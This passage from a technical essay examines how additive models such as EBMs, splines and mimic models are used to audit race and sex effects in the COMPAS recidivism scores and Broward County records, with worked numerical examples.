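| FLAM | A height for each value, with a penalty on jumps between neighbouring values | 0.742 ± 0.017 | Clear effect |
| Spline | Smooth curve segments joined together | 0.743 ± 0.015 | Strong effect |

The differences in AUC were far smaller than the variation between splits, and the model with the flattest race curve had the highest AUC of the four. The methods also produced different curves for other inputs. For length of stay, FLAM's curve was flat while the spline's rose steeply, partly because splines extrapolate too confidently where the data include few people.

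Chance in the records probably doesn't explain why the race curves differ, because every method used the same records. The differences more likely come from the training methods.

### Taking turns or picking the strongest input

A standard EBM of that time updated the race curve a little in every cycle, even if race was a weak predictor. EBM-BF, which Chang and colleagues built for comparison, checks all the inputs before each step and updates only the one that would reduce the error most. Stronger inputs that are correlated with race can then absorb much of the signal from race before the race curve is updated.

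In a hypothetical set of records, half the people belong to group A and half to group B. In group B, 70% have a prior arrest, compared with 30% in group A. To keep the arithmetic simple, the outcome is a number rather than a yes or no. A prior arrest adds 1 to it on average, and belonging to group B adds 0.2.

Before training, the outcomes of the two groups differ by 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from group B's extra arrests. The outcomes of people with and without an arrest differ by 1.08, so the best-first program starts with the prior-arrests curve. Each step on that curve also reduces the unexplained difference between the groups. When the curve's gap reaches 0.8, the unexplained difference is 0.28 both between the groups and between people with and without an arrest. The program does not update the race curve before this point.

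| | Gap on the prior-arrest curve | Gap on the race curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the records | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Best first, stopped early | 0.80 | 0 |
| Taking turns, stopped at the same gap for arrests | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Either method, if training continues | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Both early models get the race gap wrong. The best-first model shows no gap. The taking-turns model shows one that is almost 50% too large, because early cycles attributed to race some differences that belong to prior arrests, and later cycles have not yet fully corrected this. Yet the two models capture 91% and 97% of the variation that these inputs can explain. With an outcome as noisy as rearrest, that difference would barely affect the AUC.

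Both programs would reach the same curves with enough further training. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) uses this as a test: if two fitting procedures produce different curves where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged. The test does not work for methods such as FLAM, whose penalty can keep a curve away from the best-fitting one however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues stopped training their EBMs once accuracy on the tuning records had not improved for 50 trees. Early stopping could therefore explain EBM-BF's flat race curve, but they do not report results from longer training.

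*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that two inputs' contributions remain separable as long as neither input fully determines the other, but become harder to separate as the dependence between them grows. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated artificial data in which three inputs directly affected the outcome. They then replaced one of the three with an input that had only helped to produce the one it replaced. The typical prediction error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs. An input with no direct effect can therefore have a pronounced curve in an accurate model, and that input could be race or a stand-in for race.

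Some developers add a penalty that discourages correlation between curves. Zhang and colleagues point out that if two inputs are identical, a model with this penalty will arbitrarily use one and drop the other. If race and neighbourhood were almost interchangeable in some records, such a model might have a flat race curve only because of its random starting weights.

Anyone who repeats the Broward comparison today also has to check which version of the EBM algorithm their software runs. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the standard software has used greedy steps by default since February 2024, and this may change the curves. Each greedy step updates the curve of the input that is estimated to help most. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives the current default as ten greedy steps for each step of a cycle through all the inputs. By default, the cycles no longer update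 the curves and only refresh the estimates of which input would help most.

A maintainer explains in GitHub's *Some hyperparameter questions* that pure turn-taking tended to overfit some inputs and underfit others. That is a good reason to change a prediction tool, but the new default is worrying for an audit because it closely resembles the method that hid the race effect in Broward. Setting `greedy_ratio` to 0 restores training similar to the old kind.

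### Small groups, and models without race or sex

Chang and colleagues also argue that models that rely mostly on a few inputs are unfair to minorities because they make worse predictions for small groups. They measured prediction quality with cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a model gives someone a 70% risk of reoffending, the loss is 0.36 if the person reoffends and 1.20 if not. Giving every defendant in these records the average risk would produce a loss of about 0.689.

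| Loss | Everyone (6,172) | Black (3,175) | White (2,103) | Asian (31) | Native American (11) | Women (1,175) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.586 | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.470 | 0.571 | 0.564 |
| EBM-BF | 0.589 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.558 | 0.569 |
| EBM without race | 0.587 | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.498 | 0.579 | 0.563 |
| EBM without sex | 0.588 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.540 | 0.570 |

EBM-BF's loss was 0.5% higher than the EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and one person could account for the whole difference. It is roughly what would result if the models agreed about 30 of them, while the EBM gave the last person's actual outcome a probability of 50% and EBM-BF gave it 20%. For the 11 Native American defendants, EBM-BF did better than the EBM. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the table is clear.)

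To test the explanation, Chang and colleagues retrained the EBM without race. The overall loss rose by only 0.1%, while the loss for Asian defendants rose by 6.1%. Removing sex instead raised the loss by 0.2% overall and by 1% for women. It also lowered the loss for Native American defendants by 5.3%, but that figure is unstable because it is based on only 11 people. The result for women is based on a much larger group, but the effect is small and is given without a margin of error.

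The paper's other example uses 1994 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and its minority groups are larger. EBM-BF's loss was 7.1% higher for 311 people classed as American Indian or Eskimo, and 19% higher for 271 people classed as "other". Removing sex from the EBM raised the loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. This is better evidence that ignoring an input can hurt the people for whom it matters. But EBM-BF's overall loss was 5.3% higher, so the two models were not equally good.

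A model can show a clear race gap and still predict almost as well without race. The EBM for Broward showed a clear race effect, but the row without race shows that removing this input barely reduced the model's accuracy for Black or white defendants. The other inputs made up for nearly everything the race curve had contributed.

### Choosing a method

Chang and colleagues measured how widely a model relies on its inputs. They reduced each model to its constant, then added the curves back one at a time, starting with the most useful, and tracked how quickly the error fell. A result near 0 means that one or two inputs account for almost all of the improvement, and a result near 50 means that all the inputs contribute equally.

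On the Broward records, the EBM scored 18.3 and EBM-BF 17.0, as the turn-taking explanation would predict. But FLAM scored 17.2 and the spline 17.3, and both still showed a race effect. The measure is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model hides a race effect.

In another test, they took six other datasets, kept the real inputs and generated new outcomes from known curves to measure how well each method recovered those curves. They scaled the results from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best and took each method's worst case across five kinds of generated data. FLAM averaged 53.8, one-split XGBoost 52.2, the EBM 38.1, the spline 35.1 and EBM-BF 22.8. The spline's accuracy was the most misleading, since it could predict well while getting the curves wrong.

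Their recommendation is to use tree-based additive models, specifically the EBM or XGBoost with one split per tree. The two finished almost level when Chang and colleagues added up the methods' ranks on six criteria. One criterion was how widely a model uses its inputs, with wider use counting as better. Without it, XGBoost would have won clearly. (Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, also helped develop the EBM.)

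Rewarding wide use of the inputs makes sense if the aim is to find possible discrimination, because a false alarm leads to further investigation, while people usually stop investigating when they see a flat curve. This is a reason to look at the EBM's race curve first, but it doesn't establish that the size of the gap is right. In the hypothetical example, taking turns revealed the race effect but also exaggerated it.

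### When pairs of inputs share the race effect

Even a single finished model can have several race curves if it includes pair terms. Pair terms are common because, for yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs currently default to adding three times as many of them as there are inputs. With the six Broward inputs, the default would be 18 pair terms, more than the 15 possible pairs.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that a modeller can move effects between pair terms and single curves without changing any prediction. For example, a score might rise by 1 only for people who are in group B and have a prior conviction. The simplest way to write this score uses a constant of 0, flat curves for race and convictions, and a pair term that is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else. Someone who looked only at the race curve would wrongly conclude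 that the model ignores race.

Suppose half the people are in group B and half of each group have a prior conviction. We can also write the same score so that every part averages zero.

| Person | Constant | Race | Conviction | Pair term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, conviction | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Group B, no conviction | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Group A, conviction | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
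| Group A, no conviction | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

The race curve now has a gap of 0.5, although every score is the same as before. If only a fifth of each group had a conviction, the gap would be 0.2. The gap equals the share of people with a conviction, because belonging to group B raises the score by that amount on average.

Lengerich and colleagues call the second form "pure", since the pair term contains only what the single curves cannot express. Their procedure for reaching it starts with the pair term as a table, here with a row for each racial group and a column for each conviction status:

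1. Take the average of each row, subtract it from the row and add it to the race curve. Group B's row of 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5, so it becomes +0.5 and −0.5, and group B's step on the race curve rises by 0.5.
2. Do the same with the columns and the conviction curve. The columns average +0.25 and −0.25, which leaves +0.25 and −0.25 in group B's row and the reverse in group A's.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero. One pass is enough here. When some combinations are more common than others, fixing the columns can disturb the rows, but Lengerich and colleagues proved that the amount left to move at least halves each time.
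4. Centre the single curves and put their averages into the constant. The race curve's 0.5 and 0 become +0.25 and −0.25.

The averages depend on who is in the reference population. Suppose that 60% of group B and 20% of group A have a conviction. Weighting by the actual mix of people gives a race gap of 0.36, while weighting all four combinations of race and conviction equally gives 0.5. Lengerich and colleagues tried both weightings and a mixture of the two, and argue for using the true distribution. That distribution is seldom known exactly, and the frequencies of rare combinations are the hardest to estimate.

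On the Broward records, they trained models with and without pair terms to predict reoffending, and others to predict the COMPAS score. Moving the averages changed the single-input effects considerably, and the size of those effects depended on the reference population. The paper is inconsistent about whether their direction also depended on it. According to one sentence, the choice of population occasionally reverses an effect, but according to another, it changes only the strength. The discussion doesn't address race separately, so it's unclear how much the race effect changed.

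Many effects in one of their XGBoost models also had the opposite sign to those in the other models. They describe that model as having no pair terms, so this disagreement must have come from how it was trained. An auditor can therefore face both problems in the same dataset.

The usual EBM software fits the single curves before the pair terms, so purification has less to move from the pairs into the curves. Even so, Lengerich and colleagues found that purifying such a model noticeably changed its curve for a blood test in a hospital dataset. They also note that a general preference for single curves over pair terms doesn't remove the ambiguity, because several versions of a model can satisfy it. In *pureGAM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) build the purity condition into the model, so it needs no separate purification step, and they prove that its parts are then uniquely determined.

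Even after a model is purified, its race curve can be flat while race still affects the score, because opposite effects in a pair term can cancel out. A safer measure is the total difference between the groups at each value of the other input, which is the gap on the race curve plus the gap in the pair term. In the example above, that total is 1 for people with a conviction and 0 for people without one, however the modeller writes the score.

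### Checking whether a race curve is stable

An auditor should fit more than one kind of additive model and plot their race curves together. At least one model should train on each input in turn, and at least one should pick the strongest input at each step. Training both for longer will show whether their curves are converging. If a gap between racial groups persists in both models, the choice between these training methods is unlikely to have created it. If the two models' curves still differ, the auditor should report the range, because choosing the most accurate model would have favoured the flat curve in Broward.

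Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the whole set of additive models that are nearly as good as the best one. Their method can find the smallest and largest importance that any model in the set gives to an input. They tested it on four datasets, including Broward's, and usually counted a model as good if its loss was within 1% of the best. Their loss includes penalties for complexity, so it is not directly comparable with Chang and colleagues' figures. But in those figures EBM-BF's loss was only 0.5% above the EBM's, so a 1% tolerance would probably include both the flat race curve and the visible one.

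That tolerance is wide for records of this size. A conventional 95% interval for one step on a curve would include only models whose training loss was within about 0.05% of the best. The wider set instead shows how much choice a developer has among models of almost equal accuracy. This is useful in a dispute about discrimination, because a developer who could have chosen an equally good model with no race effect will find it harder to defend one that has it. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where relevant variables are missing from the records.

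Features of a curve that depend on very few people deserve particular suspicion. Zhong and colleagues found a sharp dip in one curve of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They sampled 10,000 models from the set of good ones, and 7,012 jumped down at that point, while some of the others jumped up. Only 0.012% of the patients fell within the dip, so even a huge change to that part of the curve hardly affected the loss. The step for 11 Native American defendants on a race curve could be just as arbitrary.

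Error bars help with this, but InterpretML's come from refits (14 by default) that all use the same training method, so they cannot show that another method would have produced a flat curve. Fang and colleagues average the trees instead of adding them up, so they can mathematically derive an interval for each curve and a test of whether an input matters at all.

If the model has pair terms, the auditor should plot every pair that includes race or sex and report the total group difference at each value of the other input. InterpretML's *purify* function can do the purification. It takes a pair table and returns the pure version, a curve for each of the two inputs, and a constant. It also requires a weight for each cell of the table, so the user has to choose a reference population.

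Anyone who publishes a race curve from a model with pair terms should state which population they averaged those terms over. Two counties could use the same model and give identical scores to identical people, yet publish race gaps of 0.5 and 0.2 because half of defendants in the first county have a prior conviction and a fifth in the second do.

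## Rebuilding the COMPAS score from outside

Most of the race curves discussed so far come from models that predict arrests, so they describe the Broward records rather than COMPAS. But the records also contain the COMPAS scores, and researchers can train an additive model to predict those instead. This is called a mimic model, a transparent model trained to reproduce the scores of another model that outsiders cannot inspect. Tan, Caruana and colleagues built one for COMPAS in *Distill-and-Compare* (2018). The mimic model's race curve was not flat, although COMPAS does not use race as an input.

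### Distill-and-Compare

To audit COMPAS, Tan and colleagues needed only a file with scores, outcomes and some of the inputs. Many other audit methods require running the tool on altered cases, which outsiders cannot do with COMPAS.

A mimic's curves are hard to judge alone. If young defendants get higher scores, the tool might be unfair to them, or they might simply reoffend more often. The method therefore trains two models on the same people and inputs, then compares them:

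1. The mimic predicts each person's risk score. Training minimises the average squared difference between its predictions and the real scores.
2. The outcome model predicts whether each person reoffended.
3. The two sets of curves need a common scale, because scores come in points and the outcome model adds in log-odds. For COMPAS, the log-odds of reoffending rose in nearly a straight line with the score, so the researchers used the scores as they were. For tools where the line was bent, they first transformed the scores to straighten it.
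4. For each value of each input, the researchers subtract the outcome model's contribution from the mimic's. A positive difference means that the tool assigns more risk to that value than the recorded outcomes support.
5. They calculate a confidence interval for each difference.

Both models are additive and made of short trees, from the same family as the EBM. They share one training method, which matters because Chang and colleagues found that different methods can produce different curves from the same records.

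For the intervals, the researchers retrain both models on many overlapping samples of the records and measure how much the curves vary. If $s$ is the mimic's contribution and $o$ is the outcome model's, the 95% interval is

$$(s - o) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(o) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(s, o)}$$

The covariance matters because an unusual sample tends to shift both curves in the same direction. Suppose the racial gap is 0.45 in the mimic and 0.25 in the outcome model, with variances of 0.0064 and 0.0049 and a covariance of 0.002. The difference of 0.20 has an interval from 0.03 to 0.37. Without the covariance, the interval would run from −0.01 to 0.41, so chance could explain the difference.

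Tan and colleagues call these intervals conservative. Fang and colleagues later tested intervals from refitted EBMs and found them far too narrow, which gives some reason to doubt that claim.

### Checks on two scores with known inputs

The researchers first tried the method on a published formula for the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. The formula gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if the sight or sound of criminal activity was a secondary reason, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops from 2012 with this formula and trained a mimic on 40 inputs. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other inputs weights of zero.

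The second check used the Chicago police department's score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The department released 16 inputs and said the score used only eight. A mimic trained on all 16 gave essentially no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to those eight, so the mimic was not just learning what predicts shootings.

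These are good checks, but they are easier than COMPAS because the mimic had every input that the real score used.

### The COMPAS curves

The table summarises how the COMPAS mimic differed from the outcome model.

| Input | Mimic compared with outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Similar over most of the range |
| Age 20 to 70 | Similar |
| Age 18 and 19 | Low risk in the mimic, about the highest risk in the outcome model |
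| Age over 70 | Different, with intervals that do not overlap |
| Race | Higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants |
| Sex | Higher risk for women and lower risk for men |

The age differences involve few people. Only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, and 0.5% were over 70.

The mimic's gap between Black and white defendants was wider than the gap in recorded reoffending among people with the same values on the other inputs. This is compatible with the calibration figures, in which Black defendants reoffended at least as often as white defendants with the same score. The mimic compares people with the same record, whereas the calibration figures compare people with the same score, whose records can be very different.

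The result for sex is odder, because the mimic assigned more risk to women even though men reoffended more often. ProPublica's regression had found a similar pattern in the general score, but it used the same scores, so it does not confirm the result. Ranking within each sex could explain the pattern, and so could a missing input on which women tend to look riskier, perhaps employment. If men and women with the same unranked raw score regularly got different scores from 1 to 10, ranking within each sex would be the likely reason.

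### What the race curve measures

COMPAS does not use race as an input, so the mimic's race curve measures the average difference in score between racial groups whose members match on the mimic's other inputs. The curve would be flat if those inputs included everything COMPAS uses and the mimic could represent COMPAS's formula.

Suppose a hypothetical tool ignores race and adds 2 points for being out of work. If 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants with the same age and record are out of work, a mimic without employment as an input would have a race curve 0.4 points higher for Black defendants. That gap would disappear if employment were added as an input.

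A gap on a mimic's race curve means that Black defendants get higher scores, on average, than white defendants whose recorded histories look the same, and a court might reasonably ask why. But the curve cannot show which hidden input produces the gap or whether using that input is justified.

Even when the race curve is flat, a tool's scores can differ greatly by race if its other inputs do. In Chicago, the flat curve meant only that race added nothing once the mimic knew the eight inputs that the police used. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that such a curve would indicate whether a tool is racially biased even if race was not an input.

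### Signs of missing inputs

The COMPAS mimic was not very accurate. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.01 points on the 1-to-10 scale, enough to turn a low-risk 4 into a medium-risk 6. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, guessing the average for everybody would give an error of about 2.9, and the mimic would have explained roughly half of the variation.

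A more complicated model did not help. A random forest, which can combine inputs freely, had an error of 2.02, and a plain linear model had 2.11. More data barely helped. Adding about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes lowered the mimic's error to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. The remaining error therefore probably comes mainly from missing inputs.

Tan and colleagues tested whether COMPAS uses inputs that their models lack. If COMPAS uses employment, for example, and employment also predicts reoffending, then leaving it out of both the mimic and the outcome model will tend to make them wrong about some of the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13. It was close to zero for the stop-and-frisk and Chicago scores and for those of the online lender Lending Club. Reoffending is so hard to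 predict that even an important missing input might not produce a large correlation.

The test detects missing inputs only if they help to predict the outcome. It could therefore miss an input that raised Black defendants' scores without predicting reoffending, which would be the hardest kind to defend.

### The lowest score at each age

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say that Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form for COMPAS but could not recover its curves with so many inputs missing. For example, if age is correlated with the missing inputs, the mimic's age curve will include part of their effect.

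Rudin and colleagues started from the vendor's documentation, which describes the violence score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and subscales, with negative weights on both ages. Each subscale combines the answers to several questions into one number. The next table shows how many of those answers they could get from public records.

| Subscale | Answers available | Score that uses it |
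|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence |
| Education and work | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

With so much missing, they did not try to fit everybody's score. They plotted raw scores against age and looked only at the lowest score at each age. If the subscales can only add risk, the lowest score should belong to someone for whom they add nothing. What remains is the effect of age. Four assumptions make this work:

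- The raw score is a sum of separate contributions from age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
- No subscale ever makes a negative contribution.
- At any given age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone whose first arrest came at that age and whose subscales all contribute zero.
- The data include such a person for most ages.

Plotted against age, the lowest scores formed a bent line, but they would form a straight one if the documentation were literally correct. Rudin and colleagues approximated the bent line with three straight pieces for the general score, which meet at about ages 33 and 50, and four for the violence score.

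| Age | Formula for the general score | General | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.056 × 20 − 0.181 | −1.30 | −2.29 |
| 40 | −0.033 × 40 − 0.961 | −2.28 | −3.75 |
| 60 | −0.021 × 60 − 1.534 | −2.79 | −4.43 |

The general score falls by 0.98 between ages 20 and 40 but by only 0.51 between 40 and 60. The violence score falls fastest among the youngest adults, by about 0.2 a year until nearly age 22.

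Part of the bend could be an artefact. The fit for the general score used only 100 people, and the researchers could not check whether any of them had zero points on the subscales for work and drug use. If the true line were straight but every older defendant had some points from those subscales, the lowest observed scores at older ages would be too high and the line would seem to flatten. But this would explain the whole bend at 60 only if even the lowest-scoring defendants of that age had about 0.75 points from other parts of the score.

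The curve also combines two inputs, current age and age at first arrest. These are equal for the people who define the curve, so the lowest score includes the contributions of both. Rudin and colleagues treat the curve as the effect of current age alone, partly because they could find no separate effect of age at first arrest.

The reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues still gives a more believable result for teenagers, with the age contribution highest at 18. In Tan's mimic, 18- and 19-year-olds had low risk, which Tan and colleagues thought might be because COMPAS handles combinations of inputs poorly. If the reconstruction is right, the dip in the mimic could instead come from missing inputs that tend to be low for teenagers, such as the length of their drug use.

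### How much race improves the predictions

After estimating the age curve, Rudin and colleagues subtracted it from everyone's raw score. They then tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. The table gives the typical errors in raw-score points.

| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violence, without race | Violence, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
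| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. They reasoned that the missing subscales were probably highly correlated with race. If those subscales accounted for most of what age and criminal history left unexplained, adding race should have made the COMPAS score much easier to predict.

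The small improvement does not imply a small racial gap. If two groups of equal size differ by $d$ points, leaving out race adds only $d^2/4$ to the average squared error. For boosted trees and the general score, adding race lowers the squared error from 0.271 to 0.256. If race is unrelated to the other inputs, this reduction implies a gap of about 0.25 points, and the other three methods give 0.20 to 0.22. On the reconstructed age curve, the scores at 20 and at about 24 and a half differ by 0.25 points.

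This is a rough calculation. About half of the defendants were Black, but the others were not all white. Some of the gain could be due to chance, although adding race lowered the error in all eight comparisons. If race is correlated with the other inputs, the gap would have to be larger to produce the same gain. I would not call a gap equivalent to four years of age negligible, even though adding race hardly improves the predictions.

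### The objection to ProPublica

Rudin and colleagues also argue that ProPublica's regression handled age too crudely. It sorted defendants into three age bands and ignored age differences within each band, although age's contribution to the score falls steadily within each one. In an earlier version of the paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrongly wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. They corrected this in the published version.

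The objection about the bands is sound. According to the earlier version, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Suppose that within the band from 25 to 45, the average age was 30 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The reconstructed age curve would put Black defendants' raw scores about 0.17 higher, and this difference would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

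Coarse age bands probably do not explain the whole race effect. Tan's mimic had a flexible age curve and still showed a racial gap, and race still improved the predictions after Rudin and colleagues subtracted age. ProPublica's estimate may well be too large, but its basic finding of a racial gap among people with similar records still holds.

Age alone can produce a substantial racial disparity, but Rudin and colleagues overstate this when they write that a model based only on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. In the earlier version, they tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, roughly half the 21-point gap for COMPAS in ProPublica's figures.

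### Equivant's answer

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for equivant in 2020. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers their main points.

On age, Jackson and Mendoza said that the equation in the guide was "a clearly informal description" for practitioners, and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues inferred from this that COMPAS does transform age. In the quoted reply, Jackson and Mendoza do not quite confirm that, but they do not defend a linear relationship either. A practitioner who read the equation would have had no reason to suspect that the relationship was nonlinear.

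One of equivant's stronger technical objections concerned how Rudin and colleagues had checked whether their curve captured the whole effect of age. They had compared models with and without current age, but both sets included age at first arrest, which contains much of the same information. The similar results were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest either.

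Equivant also objected to how Rudin and colleagues had measured criminal history. After subtracting the estimated effect of age from the scores, the researchers had found surprisingly little connection between what remained and people's records. They worried that COMPAS might instead depend heavily on questions such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Equivant pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the lowest scores followed criminal history somewhat more clearly, so their original data had probably made the connection look weaker than it was.

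The same problem could affect Rudin and colleagues' list of people with long records and low scores. One person on the list had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but the lowest possible violence score. The researchers suspect that someone entered wrong or incomplete information into COMPAS. That is possible, but ProPublica also matched some scores to the wrong court records, which could give a low-risk person somebody else's history.

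Secrecy makes errors hard to correct. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He could not show that the mistake had changed his score because he did not know how the formula worked. With an additive model's curves, he could have looked up the contributions of the wrong and right answers and subtracted one from the other to find the mistake's effect on his score.

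Equivant also described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs, according to the rejoinder. If so, COMPAS is itself an additive model, and the company could publish its curves.

### Limits on reliance on race and sex

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, tried to bound how much COMPAS could rely on race and sex. Like Zhong and colleagues in later work, they studied a set of good models, in this case flexible models that predict the COMPAS violence score with a squared error at most about 10% above a reference model's.

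The data covered 3,373 Black and white defendants. A model's reliance on some inputs is measured as its squared error after those inputs are scrambled among the defendants, divided by its original squared error. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the inputs, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling them doubles the error.

| Inputs scrambled | Reference model | Range among good models | Range with 95% margin |
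|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role, possibly none, and matter less than the other three inputs. The ranking is fairly convincing, although the ranges for the two groups of inputs overlap slightly once sampling error is included.

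The upper end of the range is harder to call "modest". Suppose an additive model has a single two-group input, groups of equal size and a typical error of $E$. If the model fits the gap $d$ between the groups correctly, scrambling that input gives a ratio of $1 + d^2/(2E^2)$. A ratio of 1.56 corresponds to a gap slightly larger than the typical error. With an error of 2 points, as in Tan's mimic, that would be about 2 points on the 10-point scale. Even the reference model's 1.09 would correspond to a gap of about 0.8 points. Fisher and colleagues scrambled race and sex together, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the reliance is on race.

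The limits apply to COMPAS only if at least one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. Outsiders cannot check this. If COMPAS gave great weight to employment, a model with only five inputs might not match that reliance. Fisher and colleagues also tested the approach on artificial data where they knew the right answer. The intervals were reliable when the form of their models was moderately wrong, but failed when the mismatch was larger.

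### The claim of the sparse neural additive model

*Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) makes a bolder claim, that its model can explain COMPAS's racial bias. The paper adds a penalty to the NAM that shrinks all the weights in an input's network to zero, removing that input, unless the network improves the predictions enough. On 6,172 Broward defendants, the model kept five of 13 inputs. The paper lists prior offences, age, two-year recidivism and whether the defendant was African American among them, and says that the last "clearly demonstrates" the model's ability to explain the bias.

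The paper does not specify what the model predicted. It cannot have been two-year recidivism, because that was an input. It was probably the COMPAS risk category, as in ProPublica's regression, which would make this another model that mimics COMPAS.

Two-year recidivism is one of the five inputs, which undermines the claim. COMPAS calculated its scores before those two years began, so it cannot have used what happened in them. The model can therefore keep an input that COMPAS did not use. A better explanation is that later reoffending stands in for missing answers about work or drug use, which could affect the score and also predict reoffending. Race may have stayed in the model for the same reason.

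The choice of five inputs also depends on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers set. A linear model with its own penalty kept 12 inputs and was almost as accurate, at 75.4% compared with 75.6%. The paper's proof that the method recovers an input's true curve requires that input to be independent of the others. Race and age are correlated in the Broward records, so the proof does not cover the race curve.

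### What outsiders would need

More sophisticated models that mimic COMPAS are unlikely to reveal how it produces its racial gap, because they would still lack information from the defendants' questionnaires. Flexible models have already failed to compensate for its absence.

Equivant says that every agency using its tools has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". If so, a county could give researchers each defendant's subscale values and raw score, with names removed. If the score is a sum of a few transformed inputs, data on a few hundred defendants might be enough to recover its curves almost exactly, as happened with the weights 3, 1 and 1 in the stop-and-frisk score. A large remaining error would mean that something was still missing, but if the error were small, researchers could calculate how much of the difference between Black and white defendants' scores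 comes from age, criminal history, work and drug use.

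## When race or sex is not an input: proxies and removal

COMPAS has no race input, and the Reuters report on Amazon's tool mentions no field for sex. A model without such an input has no race or sex curve to inspect, but its other curves can still reflect much of the difference between the groups. In simple cases we can calculate how much.

### Leaving an input out

Suppose an outcome equals 1.0 times an input $x$, plus 0.5 times $r$, plus random noise. Half the people are in group B, with $r = 1$, and the rest are in group A, with $r = 0$. The input $x$, which might measure someone's criminal record, averages 1 higher in group B and has a variance of 1 within each group. The average outcome is then 1.5 higher in group B, of which 1.0 comes through $x$ and 0.5 through $r$.

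Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared error. With both inputs and plenty of records, it finds the weights 1.0 and 0.5. Without $r$, it finds a higher weight for $x$, because a high $x$ is now also a clue that someone belongs to group B. The variance of $x$ across everybody is 1.25 (1 within the groups and 0.25 from the difference between them), and its covariance with $r$ is 0.25. The best straight-line guess of $r$ therefore rises by 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, for each unit of $x$. Putting that guess in place of $r$ gives the new weight:

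$$\beta_x + \beta_r\,\alpha = 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1.1$$

Here $\beta_x$ and $\beta_r$ are the weights when the model includes $r$, and $\alpha$ is the slope of the guess. Economists call the extra 0.1 omitted-variable bias. The table compares this model with one trained on both inputs, before and after the developer sets the curve for $r$ to zero.

| Model | Weight on $x$ | Predicted gap between groups | Squared error beyond the noise |
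|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with $r$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Trained without $r$ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.050 |
| Trained with $r$, then curve set to zero | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0625 |

The model trained without $r$ gives the same prediction to any two people with the same $x$, but it still predicts a gap of 1.1 between the groups. Of that gap, 1.0 comes from the real difference in $x$. The other 0.1 is a fifth of the direct effect of $r$, which the model captures by putting more weight on $x$. The larger weight also raises predictions for members of group A with a high $x$.

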